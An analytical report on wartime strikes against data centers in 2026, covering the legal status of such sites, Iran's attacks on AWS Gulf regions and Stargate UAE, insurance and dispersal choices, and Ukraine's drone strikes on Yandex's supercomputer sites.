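Just Security explains that a data center is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, through its current or planned use, and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A contract between the site's owner and an army isn't enough. Processing intelligence at the site would count as a contribution, but storing personnel records for civilian park rangers would not. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian. An army therefore has to establish what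 a data center does before attacking it, so Iran's talk of striking "to identify" its role is a poor defense.

Attacking a site that meets this test is still illegal if the attack would do excessive harm to civilians. Lawyers disagree about how to measure that harm when civilian and military servers share a building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target, so an attacker doesn't have to weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the attacker must weigh that loss and look for a less destructive method, such as hacking the military servers or hitting only the part of the building that holds them.

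This disagreement matters to any AI company that rents space in a shared data center. Under the American view, its servers lose their legal protection if the army's servers stand next to them. The company may not know that the army's servers are there, since cloud providers don't publish who their clients are or where each client's work runs.

UNIDIR holds that an attacker must judge the military advantage of destroying a data center without regard to backups elsewhere. Just Security agrees that destroying one of several copies can still give a definite advantage, but considers it a smaller one, which makes harm to civilians harder to justify. An army that spreads its data widely therefore gives the enemy less military reason and less legal justification to attack any one building.

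The law is also unsettled on whether data counts as an object in its own right. If it doesn't, the permanent loss of customers' files in Bahrain doesn't count in the legal balance, although for many customers it was the worst part of the attack. Inconvenience, such as a banking app that won't open, doesn't count, but a loss of medical services that harmed patients would.

A researcher named Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that Amazon's Gulf data centers were very likely purely civilian and that the attack was therefore unlawful. Just Security agrees that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but says there is too little public information to be sure. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all. It still wants governments, data center owners and the companies that lease from those owners to take precautions to keep the sites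 from becoming lawful targets.

Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that whether a training site is a lawful target depends on its use at the moment of the attack. An enemy might lawfully target the site if engineers were fine-tuning a model there for use in military operations. Just Security adds that having trained the model there in the past is not enough. A lab that sells to the armed forces therefore has a legal reason to do its military fine-tuning somewhere other than its main training site.

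*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that technology companies separate military from civilian work where possible, and tell potential enemies which facilities are civilian and how an attack would harm the public. It acknowledges that many companies can't yet separate the two physically. Separation also helps only if the attacker checks what a site does and spares civilian sites. The American rule on where to keep data may have kept US military work out of Amazon's Gulf data centers, but Iran attacked them anyway.

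### Where redundancy failed

Cloud providers protect their customers mainly through redundancy, which means keeping spare copies and spare capacity. AWS has 39 regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that the zones of a region lie within 60 miles of one another so that data can pass between them quickly. If one data center fails, others take over, usually without anyone noticing.

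Separating the zones works well against fires, floods and cut cables, which rarely affect two zones at once. But drones can easily fly 60 miles, and because the zones are in the same country, a state at war with that country has reason to attack all of them. Iran's strikes crippled two of the three zones in the UAE.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose each of three zones has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. The chance of losing at least two is then about 0.03 percent. Now suppose the risk comes entirely from a 2 percent chance of war that year, in which each zone has an even chance of being hit. Each zone still has a 1 percent chance of failing, but the chance of losing at least two rises to 1 percent, more than thirty times as high.

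How customers fared depended on where they had put their copies:

| Where a customer kept its data | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| In a single zone | Lost for good in one zone; AWS is still working on the other two | Lost for good |
| In several zones of the same region | Copies outside the lost zone may be recoverable | Lost for good |
| In another region as well | Copy abroad unaffected | Copy abroad unaffected |

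Many customers in the upper rows moved out in time. Those in Bahrain had about a month between the first damage in early March and the point when the whole AWS region failed. AWS urged them to move during that month, and most did.

The others' precautions relied on the same region whose failure they were meant to guard against. One web hosting company had stored its backups in the Bahrain region with the originals, so it could only wait for AWS to restore the power, according to an outage notice copied by IsDown (2026). The software company Kong tried to move its services to undamaged zones in Bahrain, but essential AWS systems across the region were not responding, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). It restored part of the service with a temporary read-only copy. MongoDB, by contrast, expected customers who already ran their databases in several regions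 to notice little or nothing.

Keeping a live copy in another country costs money and can slow a service down. It can also be illegal, because some governments require certain data to stay within their borders. RUSI thinks the strikes weaken the case for such rules. Estonia, by contrast, already keeps a copy of important government data abroad in a "data embassy".

Redundancy would help a frontier lab less than it helps a bank. A lab can easily copy a model's weights and its research files to another continent, though each copy is another target for theft. Computing power is much harder to duplicate. AWS could find room for a Gulf bank in Europe because the bank needed a modest number of ordinary servers. A lab that lost 100,000 advanced chips would have to wait for another 100,000, which would slow its work even if backups had saved its models. It could keep a second cluster idle in case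 of war, but only at enormous cost and while its competitors used all of theirs.

### Who paid for the damage

AWS lost buildings, equipment and income. It suspended billing in both regions, so customers did not have to pay for services they could not use. There seems to be no public figure for AWS's total loss or for the share that insurers covered.

Customers lost business during the outage and then had to pay to move elsewhere. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, and the data company Snowflake all reported problems. Customers who had not copied their data in time also lost it.

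A customer that wants compensation from its provider will probably run into a force majeure clause, which excuses a company from its obligations when an event such as war makes them impossible to meet. Hickey and colleagues warn that the outcome depends heavily on the clause's wording. If a contract doesn't mention war and covers only unforeseeable events, the provider has to show that it could not have foreseen the conflict. That will be harder for contracts signed after March 2026, because the strikes showed that data centers in the Gulf can be targets. Providers therefore have good reason to name war in new contracts, and a lab that rents computing power there should expect to bear its own losses if an attack interrupts its work.

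Suing the attacker is unlikely to help. Tech Policy Press describes a century-old case in which a private company, Cuba Submarine Telegraph, sought compensation from the United States for property destroyed in wartime. The tribunal ruled for the United States because legitimate acts of war override private property rights. The company's agreements with Spain, which required it to carry official Spanish messages, counted against it. Amazon's Pentagon contracts could be used against it in the same way, though the comparison is weaker if its Gulf sites carried no military traffic. Even if Amazon won, it would have to collect the money from Iran.

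The host government is another possible source of compensation. Leeds Beckett University (2026) used Amazon's losses as a test case for investment treaties, which protect foreign companies' property. Hickey and colleagues explain that many of these treaties require the host to take reasonable care to keep an investment safe. They don't require it to prevent every attack, and some make exceptions for national security. A government that tried and failed to shoot down a drone would have a strong defense against a claim.

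### Insurance and the decision to build

Companies usually insure against losses that nobody else will pay for, but ordinary commercial property policies generally exclude war. An insurer can cover thousands of buildings against fire because they seldom burn at the same time, whereas a war can damage many of them in a week.

Companies can buy separate political-violence insurance from specialist insurers. Depending on the policy, it covers damage from terrorism, sabotage, riots or war. A data center insured against terrorism isn't necessarily covered for a missile fired by a government. Covert sabotage could also lead to a dispute over coverage, since the owner and the insurer might not be able to establish who did it.

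By August 2026 such cover had become expensive and hard to find. Goldman reported that the cost of insuring data centers was "ballooning", but gave no figure. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told him that some clients were "thinking twice" about projects and that some insurers were not comfortable with certain risks. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has some interest in making the danger sound serious. But it gains little from saying that insurers are turning business away, so that part of the account is more credible.

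Owners can't easily make their data centers more attractive to insurers. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA described data centers as giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment, and saw little that anyone could do to harden them against bombs and drones. He said the main protection was redundancy, but that protects customers' data and service, and the building's insurer would still have to pay for the damage.

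A company may still build where insurance premiums are high. A data center might cost $10 billion and earn $800 million a year in peacetime, in a place where it has a 3 percent chance each year of being destroyed. The expected loss is $300 million a year, so an insurer that charged that much would leave the owner with $500 million. But insurers have very little experience of such attacks, and a cautious one might charge 9 percent, or $900 million, which would turn the profit into a loss of $100 million a year. The owner could then build without insurance and still earn an average of $500 million a year, as long as it could survive losing $10 billion at once.

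Amazon or Google could probably survive that. A smaller developer that had borrowed most of the money could not, and its lenders would usually require insurance before lending. Expensive or unavailable cover therefore affects who builds in a dangerous region more than whether anybody builds there, and it favors the largest technology companies and government-backed projects. The Gulf states have the money and the motive to back such projects. Goldman describes them as still rich and committed to AI, and RUSI notes that the region still has cheap energy and investment funds.

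A Gulf government that promised to cover a company's losses would act as an insurer, probably at a lower price than private insurers charge. A free guarantee against preventive attacks can encourage a lab to go faster. A guarantee against wartime strikes would instead encourage companies to build in places they would otherwise consider too dangerous.

For a frontier lab that rents its computing power, the largest loss from an attack on a data center would be its place in the race, which no insurance payout can restore. The simplest way to reduce that risk is to keep the lab's most important work out of war zones.

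## Stargate UAE and the choice of where to build

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster of data centers outside Abu Dhabi, expected to cost $30 billion. G42, the Emirati AI company, is building it, and OpenAI will run its models there. Iran threatened to destroy it in April 2026, when it was still under construction. Emirati officials have since been redesigning the much larger campus it belongs to. Amazon's Gulf data centers were already running when the war began, but most of this campus has not been built yet, so its backers can still change where and how they build.

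### Why AI companies went to the Gulf

American AI companies look abroad partly because building at home is getting harder. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. In another survey, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that some counties have already suspended new data center construction and some state legislatures are considering the same. Electricity is the other obstacle, since a large campus may need power plants and transmission lines that take longer to build than the campus.

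The Gulf states offer cheap energy, empty land, quick permits and subsidies, but it is less clear how much time a company saves by building there. Brookings notes that the United States, despite its delays, still connects new sites to power faster than most of the world. The partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 and finished the first two buildings, a fifth of the cluster, about a year and a half later, in December 2026.

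Money may be the bigger attraction. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a founding partner of the American Stargate project, alongside OpenAI, Oracle and Japan's SoftBank. Bloomberg (2026) reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* that MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026. State-backed Gulf investors are also among the main backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which makes it hard for these companies to abandon the region.

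The U.S. Department of Commerce also promoted the location in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), which says that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, so data centers there can respond quickly. The time saved is small. Light in an optical fiber takes at least 32 milliseconds to travel 3,200 kilometers and back, compared with about 110 milliseconds for the round trip between Abu Dhabi and Virginia. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will hardly notice the difference, but it matters more in a spoken conversation.

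Local law is a better reason to build nearby. Gulf states passed laws in the early 2020s requiring sensitive government data to stay inside their borders, so a lab that wants their ministries as customers may need computers in the country. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

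### The bargain of 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled an AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. It was to cover ten square miles and have five gigawatts of capacity, which would make it the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it. OpenAI named the first gigawatt Stargate UAE. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

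The deal gave the UAE access to Nvidia's AI chips and other advanced American technology. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. The Commerce Department added that only large American cloud providers and other approved providers could use the campus's computing power. In 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its export rules, and G42 and certain other companies can now buy advanced chips without getting U.S. government approval for each purchase.

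OpenAI gained money for its American data centers as well as a site abroad. The UAE got its chips partly by giving up its freedom to use other suppliers. Responsible Statecraft argued in May that this removed a useful hedge, because Iran hit Amazon's data centers and did not target Chinese ones in the Gulf. That hedge might have helped an Emirati ministry that only needed to keep its website up, but it would have done little for an American lab, which depends on American chips wherever it builds.

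The deal also affected the race between labs. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, an essay republished by LCRS Politica, warned that even if only American companies could use the chips, every developer would feel competitive pressure to exploit cheap Gulf energy and capital. A lab that stayed away because it feared a war would leave those advantages to its competitors.

### Iran's threat

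On April 3, 2026, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the IRGC published a video that singled out the project, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). The video zooms in on an apparently empty patch of desert on Google Maps, then switches to a night-vision view of the site. A caption says that nothing stays hidden from Iran's sight. TechSpot reports that the video also shows photographs of executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

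Zolfaghari warned that if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iran's power and desalination plants, Iran would destroy energy and communications infrastructure belonging to Israel and to companies in the region with American shareholders. Tarre (2026) noted in *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* that the IRGC had previously named companies but never a particular facility.

OpenAI could do very little to remove this threat. The threat depended on an American decision about Iranian power stations, and its reference to American shareholders would cover any American lab. As with any wartime strike, OpenAI could lower its risk by building elsewhere but not by slowing its research.

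The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war. The location had not been public before the video, but two people confirmed it to Reuters. A base may bring air defenses, but it also draws missile attacks, and some missiles will miss or fall in pieces. In Dubai, debris from an intercepted drone slightly damaged the front of a building that Oracle uses.

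Tarre found no confirmed attack on the campus as of April 7. An attack at that point would mostly have destroyed unfinished buildings. The first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 Nvidia chips, so the campus becomes a far more valuable target as the owners install them.

### The revised plan

Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after Iran's first attacks. Reuters described the results in September in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which The Straits Times published. The article relied on six unnamed people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives.

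Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, retold the story under a headline that treats the dispersal as settled. Reuters was more careful:

| Measure | Status in September 2026 | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the first phase at the original site, with some protection against air attack | Expected | Two |
| Spread the rest of the project across the country | Likely | Four |
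| Add drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming | Part of the redesign | Three |
| Use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling | Likely | One |
| Put some data centers underground | Under consideration | Four |
| Put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains | Under consideration | Two |

Reuters could not find out how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. Only the first row has clearly progressed since then. In December, G42's subsidiary Khazna announced that it had finished the first two buildings, was starting to commission them and was preparing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. How much extra protection these buildings have is not public.

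G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that it continually reviewed the project's details against security and resilience standards. OpenAI reported "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities". Neither company denied the redesign. Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco didn't respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

The Emirati state seems to be leading the redesign, which makes this case different from Amazon's. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls the project's owner, G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so he can help decide which sites the country's air defenses protect. Private companies can't normally buy missile batteries, though they can build with thicker concrete. The UAE also has its own reasons to pay. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states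 that had marketed themselves as safe havens, and that they would all look for ways to reassure investors.

OpenAI may pay for some of this through higher prices. If it doesn't, the UAE is subsidizing the decision to build in a dangerous place, much as a free guarantee against losses would.

The plan to put military data inside mountains could also help OpenAI. Military work can make a shared data center a lawful target, so moving that work elsewhere would weaken the legal case for attacking the buildings that OpenAI uses. It might not deter Iran, which threatened the site because of its American connections.

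Brookings warns that hardened buildings, jamming and air defenses are expensive and may still fail against a long campaign of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

### One campus or many sites

Engineers like to put AI chips close together because the chips exchange data throughout training. The chips divide up the model and the data, and in each training step they do their share of the calculation, exchange results and adjust the model. Chips that share a single layer of the model exchange data many times within each step, so they have to be in the same rack or at least the same building. Groups of chips that each hold a complete copy of the model can be farther apart, because they only have to combine their results once per step.

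Even that takes a very fast connection. Training a model with a trillion parameters, its adjustable numbers, produces about two terabytes of corrections per step, at two bytes each. A link that carries ten terabits per second can send them in 1.6 seconds, while a one-terabit link needs 16. If the calculation for each step takes ten seconds, chips on the slower link could be idle for longer than they compute, unless engineers overlap the transfer with the calculation.

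Distance is a smaller problem than network capacity in a country the size of the UAE, since light crosses 200 kilometers of fiber in about a millisecond. Engineers can reduce traffic between sites by letting each one train alone for hundreds of steps before merging the results. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between merges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

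Serving users is much easier to spread out. A finished model can run on a small group of chips, and each group can serve its own users independently. If a missile destroys one site, software can redirect its users to another site with room for them. The main drawback is that every site needs a copy of the weights and enough security to prevent their theft.

Dispersal hinders the largest training runs most and serving users least, with other work in between. Researchers run many small experiments that each fit in one building. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of practice answers and learns from the ones that score well. Scattered sites can produce the answers and send them to a central site, which updates the model.

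As Brookings points out, training can take place almost anywhere, while users benefit from having the computers that answer them nearby. Training therefore has the least need to be in the Gulf, even though it has the greatest need for one enormous campus. A lab could train its models in Texas and serve the region from several smaller Emirati sites. Tarre describes Stargate UAE as a place for both training and serving users. A dispersed second phase would be better suited to serving users, and demand may be shifting toward that work. Brookings finds signs that training accounts for a shrinking share of AI computing, although the data are poor.

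Dispersal also requires more equipment and staff. A one-gigawatt campus might run on twenty 50-megawatt generators and keep one spare, but five sites with four generators each would need five spares. Each site also needs its own cooling, guards, technicians and air defenses. Air defenses may be the hardest to add, because a country at war has a limited number of interceptors and also wants to protect its airports and cities.

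In return, the owners get protection against losing everything at once. If each site has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in a war, a company with one campus has a 10 percent chance of losing all its computing power. With five equal sites and independent attacks, that chance drops to one in 100,000, but the average loss is still a tenth of the total, and the chance of losing at least one site is 41 percent. A company that serves users would probably accept this trade. It is less attractive for a training run that spans all five sites, because losing any site would interrupt the run until engineers restarted it from a saved copy on the remaining chips.

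Dispersal lowers the average loss only if the attacker runs short of weapons or can't find all the sites. If Iran could manage just one successful strike, dispersal would cut the damage by four fifths. But Iran hit two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE, so it is risky to assume that strikes on different sites would succeed or fail independently.

The sites would also share power stations and undersea cables. *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (The Straits Times, October 2026), another Reuters report, described plans to cut internet links in the Gulf and delay repairs. Iran has identified seven cables under the Strait of Hormuz as possible targets and has again threatened data centers and AI facilities.

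Frederic Schneider, a researcher quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve* (2026), thinks that attacks on cables and data centers together would do more harm than the two separately. A company that loses a data center normally uses the cables to move its work abroad. He expects a combined attack to cause weeks or months of poor service, though probably not a complete blackout. A lab that spread its data centers across the UAE could still serve Emirati customers during such an outage, but it would struggle to reach the rest of the half of humanity cited in the Commerce Department's announcement.

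### The arguments for leaving and for staying

Bartnick (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley's Bad Bet on the Gulf*, a Foreign Affairs essay, that the AI build-out in the Gulf was doomed from the start. Others had opposed it before the war. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* pointed to Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway as more reliable allies with plenty of energy. It also argued that selling chips to Gulf companies would leave fewer for American companies to buy. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want democracies to build AI infrastructure together and think these countries have only a short time to pull ahead.

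The Brookings paper warns that if much of America's AI computing ended up in the Gulf, host governments could use it as leverage in a dispute, and the United States might have to promise to defend the data centers. The host can offer guarantees on access and customers, but no agreement can rule out a successful missile strike. Google's charitable arm funds this Brookings project, and Google competes with OpenAI, but the paper does not oppose foreign sites and is mostly about which work belongs where.

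The war has made these objections more pressing for company directors. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* asks how a board could justify a ten-year commitment in a region under threat from missiles and drones. It also suggests that Iran treated the UAE more harshly than states with looser ties to Washington and Israel, which might lead a cautious company to favor Qatar. But the article also describes strikes that halted Qatar's gas production and a forecast that a long war could shrink its economy by 14 percent, so looser ties gave Qatar only limited protection.

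Soliman defends the Gulf projects in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, published in Foreign Policy, and rejects the belief that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. The Emirati redesign partly supports him because its methods are familiar. China, Europe and the United States already have data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves. But nobody has yet protected a gigawatt of AI chips this way, and the heat from the chips makes doing so harder.

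An earlier essay in Foreign Policy argued that if the United States turned away from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, China would quickly take its place. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* replied that China couldn't make enough advanced AI chips to offer the Gulf a better deal. Either way, the risk of China stepping in is mainly a reason for Washington to want the projects. A lab would care about it only if it expected to lose customers in the region to Chinese competitors.

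For a lab, speed and money are better reasons to stay. Suppose a Gulf cluster would open a year earlier than one at home, the head start is worth $5 billion to the lab, and an attack in the first five years would cost it $15 billion. The Gulf is the better choice if the chance of an attack over those five years is below one in three, or about 8 percent a year. A lab in a close race might therefore accept a lot of danger. But if the redesign for safety used up half of the head start, the benefit of building there would also halve, and the lab should accept less than 4 percent a year unless the redesign also reduced the damage.

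The figures are invented, and two are in real doubt because nobody knows how likely an attack is and American sites may open as quickly as Emirati ones. The argument for staying in the UAE is stronger for computers that serve local customers, since a lab can't serve them equally well from Texas if the law requires their data to stay in the country.

### What companies have done so far

Most publicly discussed projects have continued. Microsoft had committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the UAE, and xAI had announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. Both were still under construction the month after the first strikes, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar would go ahead.

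Work also continued at the Abu Dhabi campus during the war, after the companies took steps to protect their staff. In September, Khazna told Bloomberg that it had seen no drop in demand or confidence among its customers, though it sells data center space and was unlikely to admit to one. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still planned more than six gigawatts of capacity.

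American cloud providers made smaller promises. Microsoft confirmed that its new Saudi cloud region would open in November 2026. Amazon, whose data centers Iran had bombed, announced up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028. Amazon's plan is a sign of continued interest, but 50 megawatts is only one percent of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus.

Companies announce new projects more readily than they admit to dropping old ones, so these examples probably make the industry look more confident than it is. Foreign Policy asked companies threatened by Iran about their current and future investments in the region, and all declined to comment or didn't reply. An adviser to data center operators told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some foreign investors were carrying on and others were waiting to see what happened. Tarre reported in April that some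 investors were considering Northern Europe, India and Southeast Asia instead.

OpenAI has scaled back some of its foreign plans, but the cuts Bloomberg reported were to Stargate sites outside the UAE. The Abu Dhabi project has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI has dropped the name from its newer projects too, so this is more likely a change of branding than an attempt to attract less attention from Iran.

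Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, expects the big cloud providers to spread their data centers around the world as a hedge. He told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but without long-term commitments from those providers, the funds risk owning high-tech buildings without servers. The danger of attack may therefore lead first to shorter contracts and fewer chips, while construction continues.

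Emirati developers show little sign of that slowdown. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is about to deliver another 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman. *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (MEED, 2026) reports that Centix Global AI has signed a framework agreement for the first part of a separate project.

OpenAI has also drawn closer to Abu Dhabi. In early November, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported a series of new agreements with the emirate's government, energy companies and state investors. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Seeking their money makes it harder for OpenAI to say that the UAE is too dangerous to build in.

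## Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Yandex operates Russia's leading search engine, taxi and delivery apps and a large cloud business, and it trains its own AI models. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of its six largest data centers, including the two that held its supercomputers. Yandex lost equipment, customers and training time at once because it runs its own data centers, whereas OpenAI will be a tenant in Abu Dhabi. The attacks are the closest so far to a direct test of what happens when a state disables a private developer's training computers.

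### Three data centers in four days

Russia had already been bombing data centers in Ukraine. A July strike damaged a large one in Kyiv and forced several internet providers to suspend at least part of their service, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (2026). Many more strikes on the city's data centers followed in September.

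Ukraine's first strike on Yandex hit the town of Sasovo. The data center there stands next to the workshops of Sasta, which makes machinery for Russia's defense industry, so it was unclear at first whether Ukraine was aiming at Yandex. That evening President Volodymyr Zelensky described the strike as retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers (Feoktistov 2026, *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner*). Two more strikes on Yandex within three days made it clear that Ukraine was targeting the company.

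| Data center | Attack | Immediate effect | Supercomputers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo, Ryazan region | Night of October 7–8 | Shut down completely, with part of the building burned | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Kaluga, Yandex's largest | October 9 | Several modules failed | None |
| Vladimir | Night of October 10–11 | Shut down completely | Galushkin |

Yandex confirmed the shutdowns and said nobody was hurt. On October 14, drones attacked a data center in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, a bank that also develops AI. The bank's first deputy chairman said its systems were working normally afterward, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Circulates Data Center Defense Guidance After Drone Strikes* (2026). The site was reportedly still under construction, so the bank may not have had much running there.

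According to Zelensky, these were wartime strikes, so Yandex could not have made itself safer by training its models more slowly. It was probably an attractive target because so much of the Russian internet depended on it. The strikes took down more than 30 of Yandex's own services and disrupted banks, shops, property listings and news sites that rented its servers. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) found disruption in at least six countries. Ukraine would have had much less to disrupt at a company that only did AI research.

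### Were the supercomputers damaged?

Yandex uses its three supercomputers only for machine learning. The most powerful, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips and ranked 19th in the world in November 2021, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. By June 2026 it had fallen to 101st, and the other two, Galushkin and Lyapunov, ranked 134th and 161st. All three are small by the standards of frontier labs. The Amazon data center in Indiana that Anthropic used to build Claude has about 300 times as many AI chips as Chervonenkis.

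None of the three could run after its data center shut down, so Ukraine certainly interrupted their work. It is disputed whether Ukraine also damaged them.

On October 15 the science news site T-invariant published interviews with four computing specialists, all convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Their main reason, according to Meduza's translation, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), was the cooling system. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which fans draw through filters and then past the racks. During a fire, the fans can also pull in soot and ash. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so tiny particles can bridge the closely spaced metal tracks on a circuit board and cause short circuits. Smoke can also corrode the metal. A fire can therefore ruin servers that the flames never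 reach, though much depends on the condition of the filters.

Yandex had begun adding liquid cooling in the summer of 2026. The specialists thought this would protect equipment better in a fire, but doubted the company had finished converting all its data centers. They estimated that cleaning the machines could take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

The specialists inferred this from the design of the buildings, since they had not inspected the machines. On October 26, in its first comment on the subject, Yandex said the strikes had not damaged any of the supercomputers. It had moved them to new sites and was setting them up there, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

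Yandex knows the condition of its machines, but it also has customers and investors to reassure. Outside evidence is inconclusive. In *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers* (2026), Meduza concluded from satellite images that the wing housing the Sasovo data center had burned down completely. If so, it is hard to see how two supercomputers inside survived. But the open-source analysts Dnipro Osint estimated that fire had destroyed only a third of the data center, in which case Yandex's account could be true. Yandex's claim that it moved the machines is also quite specific, and the company would look foolish if they never came back into use.

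Even by its own account, Yandex lost time to the strikes. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes Yandex's promise to return the machines to work "once brought back online", so they were still off on October 26. By then Chervonenkis and Lyapunov had been idle for 18 days and Galushkin for 15.

The small size of the machines probably helped. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three work independently and can be in different places, so Yandex did not need to find one building with enough power, cooling and space for all of them. A lab with hundreds of thousands of chips in one cluster couldn't easily move them to another site, even if every chip survived.

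### Replacing what burned

Yandex also has to replace ordinary servers, cooling equipment and power systems. A source in the IT industry told the Russian business daily Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, and that Yandex would have to buy through several channels, some of them abroad, to get the equipment sooner. Others in the market thought it nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of 2026. These forecasts are compatible with the T-invariant specialists' estimate of years, which applies to damaged Nvidia chips.

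The same physical damage would probably delay an American lab less than Yandex, largely because of sanctions. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Yandex and Sberbank bought foreign chips, networking equipment and storage off the shelf, according to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025). The United States and its allies now restrict those sales. An American lab that lost a data center wouldn't have to get around export controls to replace it. However, it would have more to lose from each month of delay, because Yandex was already years behind the leading labs and sells mainly to Russian speakers.

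### Too little spare capacity

Yandex had prepared to lose one data center. BBC News Russian reported that the company regularly shut down one of its six main sites as a drill and moved the work to the other five. Ukraine's strikes shut down two of the sites and damaged a third. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud service went into emergency mode, which one analyst took to mean that it had "run out of spare capacity", according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* (2026).

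Preparing for this would have been expensive. Suppose a company has six equal data centers and just enough spare capacity to survive the loss of one, so it can normally use five sixths of its machines. If it loses two sites, it cannot run a fifth of its work, and if it loses three, it cannot run two fifths. To survive the loss of three, it would have to leave half its machines idle in peacetime.

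Other Russian providers could not easily take over the work either. The strikes removed about 115 megawatts of Yandex's capacity from a market already short of 150 to 200 megawatts, according to Kommersant's *Цели обработки данных* (2026). Yandex still told its customers to arrange backup with three competitors, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, and agreed with those companies to speed up the transfers.

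Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. The company hasn't said how many the attacks affected, and some of those who moved may never come back. That would benefit its competitors, but after Sberbank was attacked three days after the last strike on Yandex, every large Russian operator had reason to fear it could be next.

Yandex restored most of what its customers had lost. By October 29 the key functions of all its services were working again, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). On November 10, however, the company admitted that it could not recover 2.84 percent of the customer data in its cloud, which Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) put at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed critical damage to equipment and said that the affected customers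 had kept no backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. By December 2 Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Yandex Disk, its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак* (2026).

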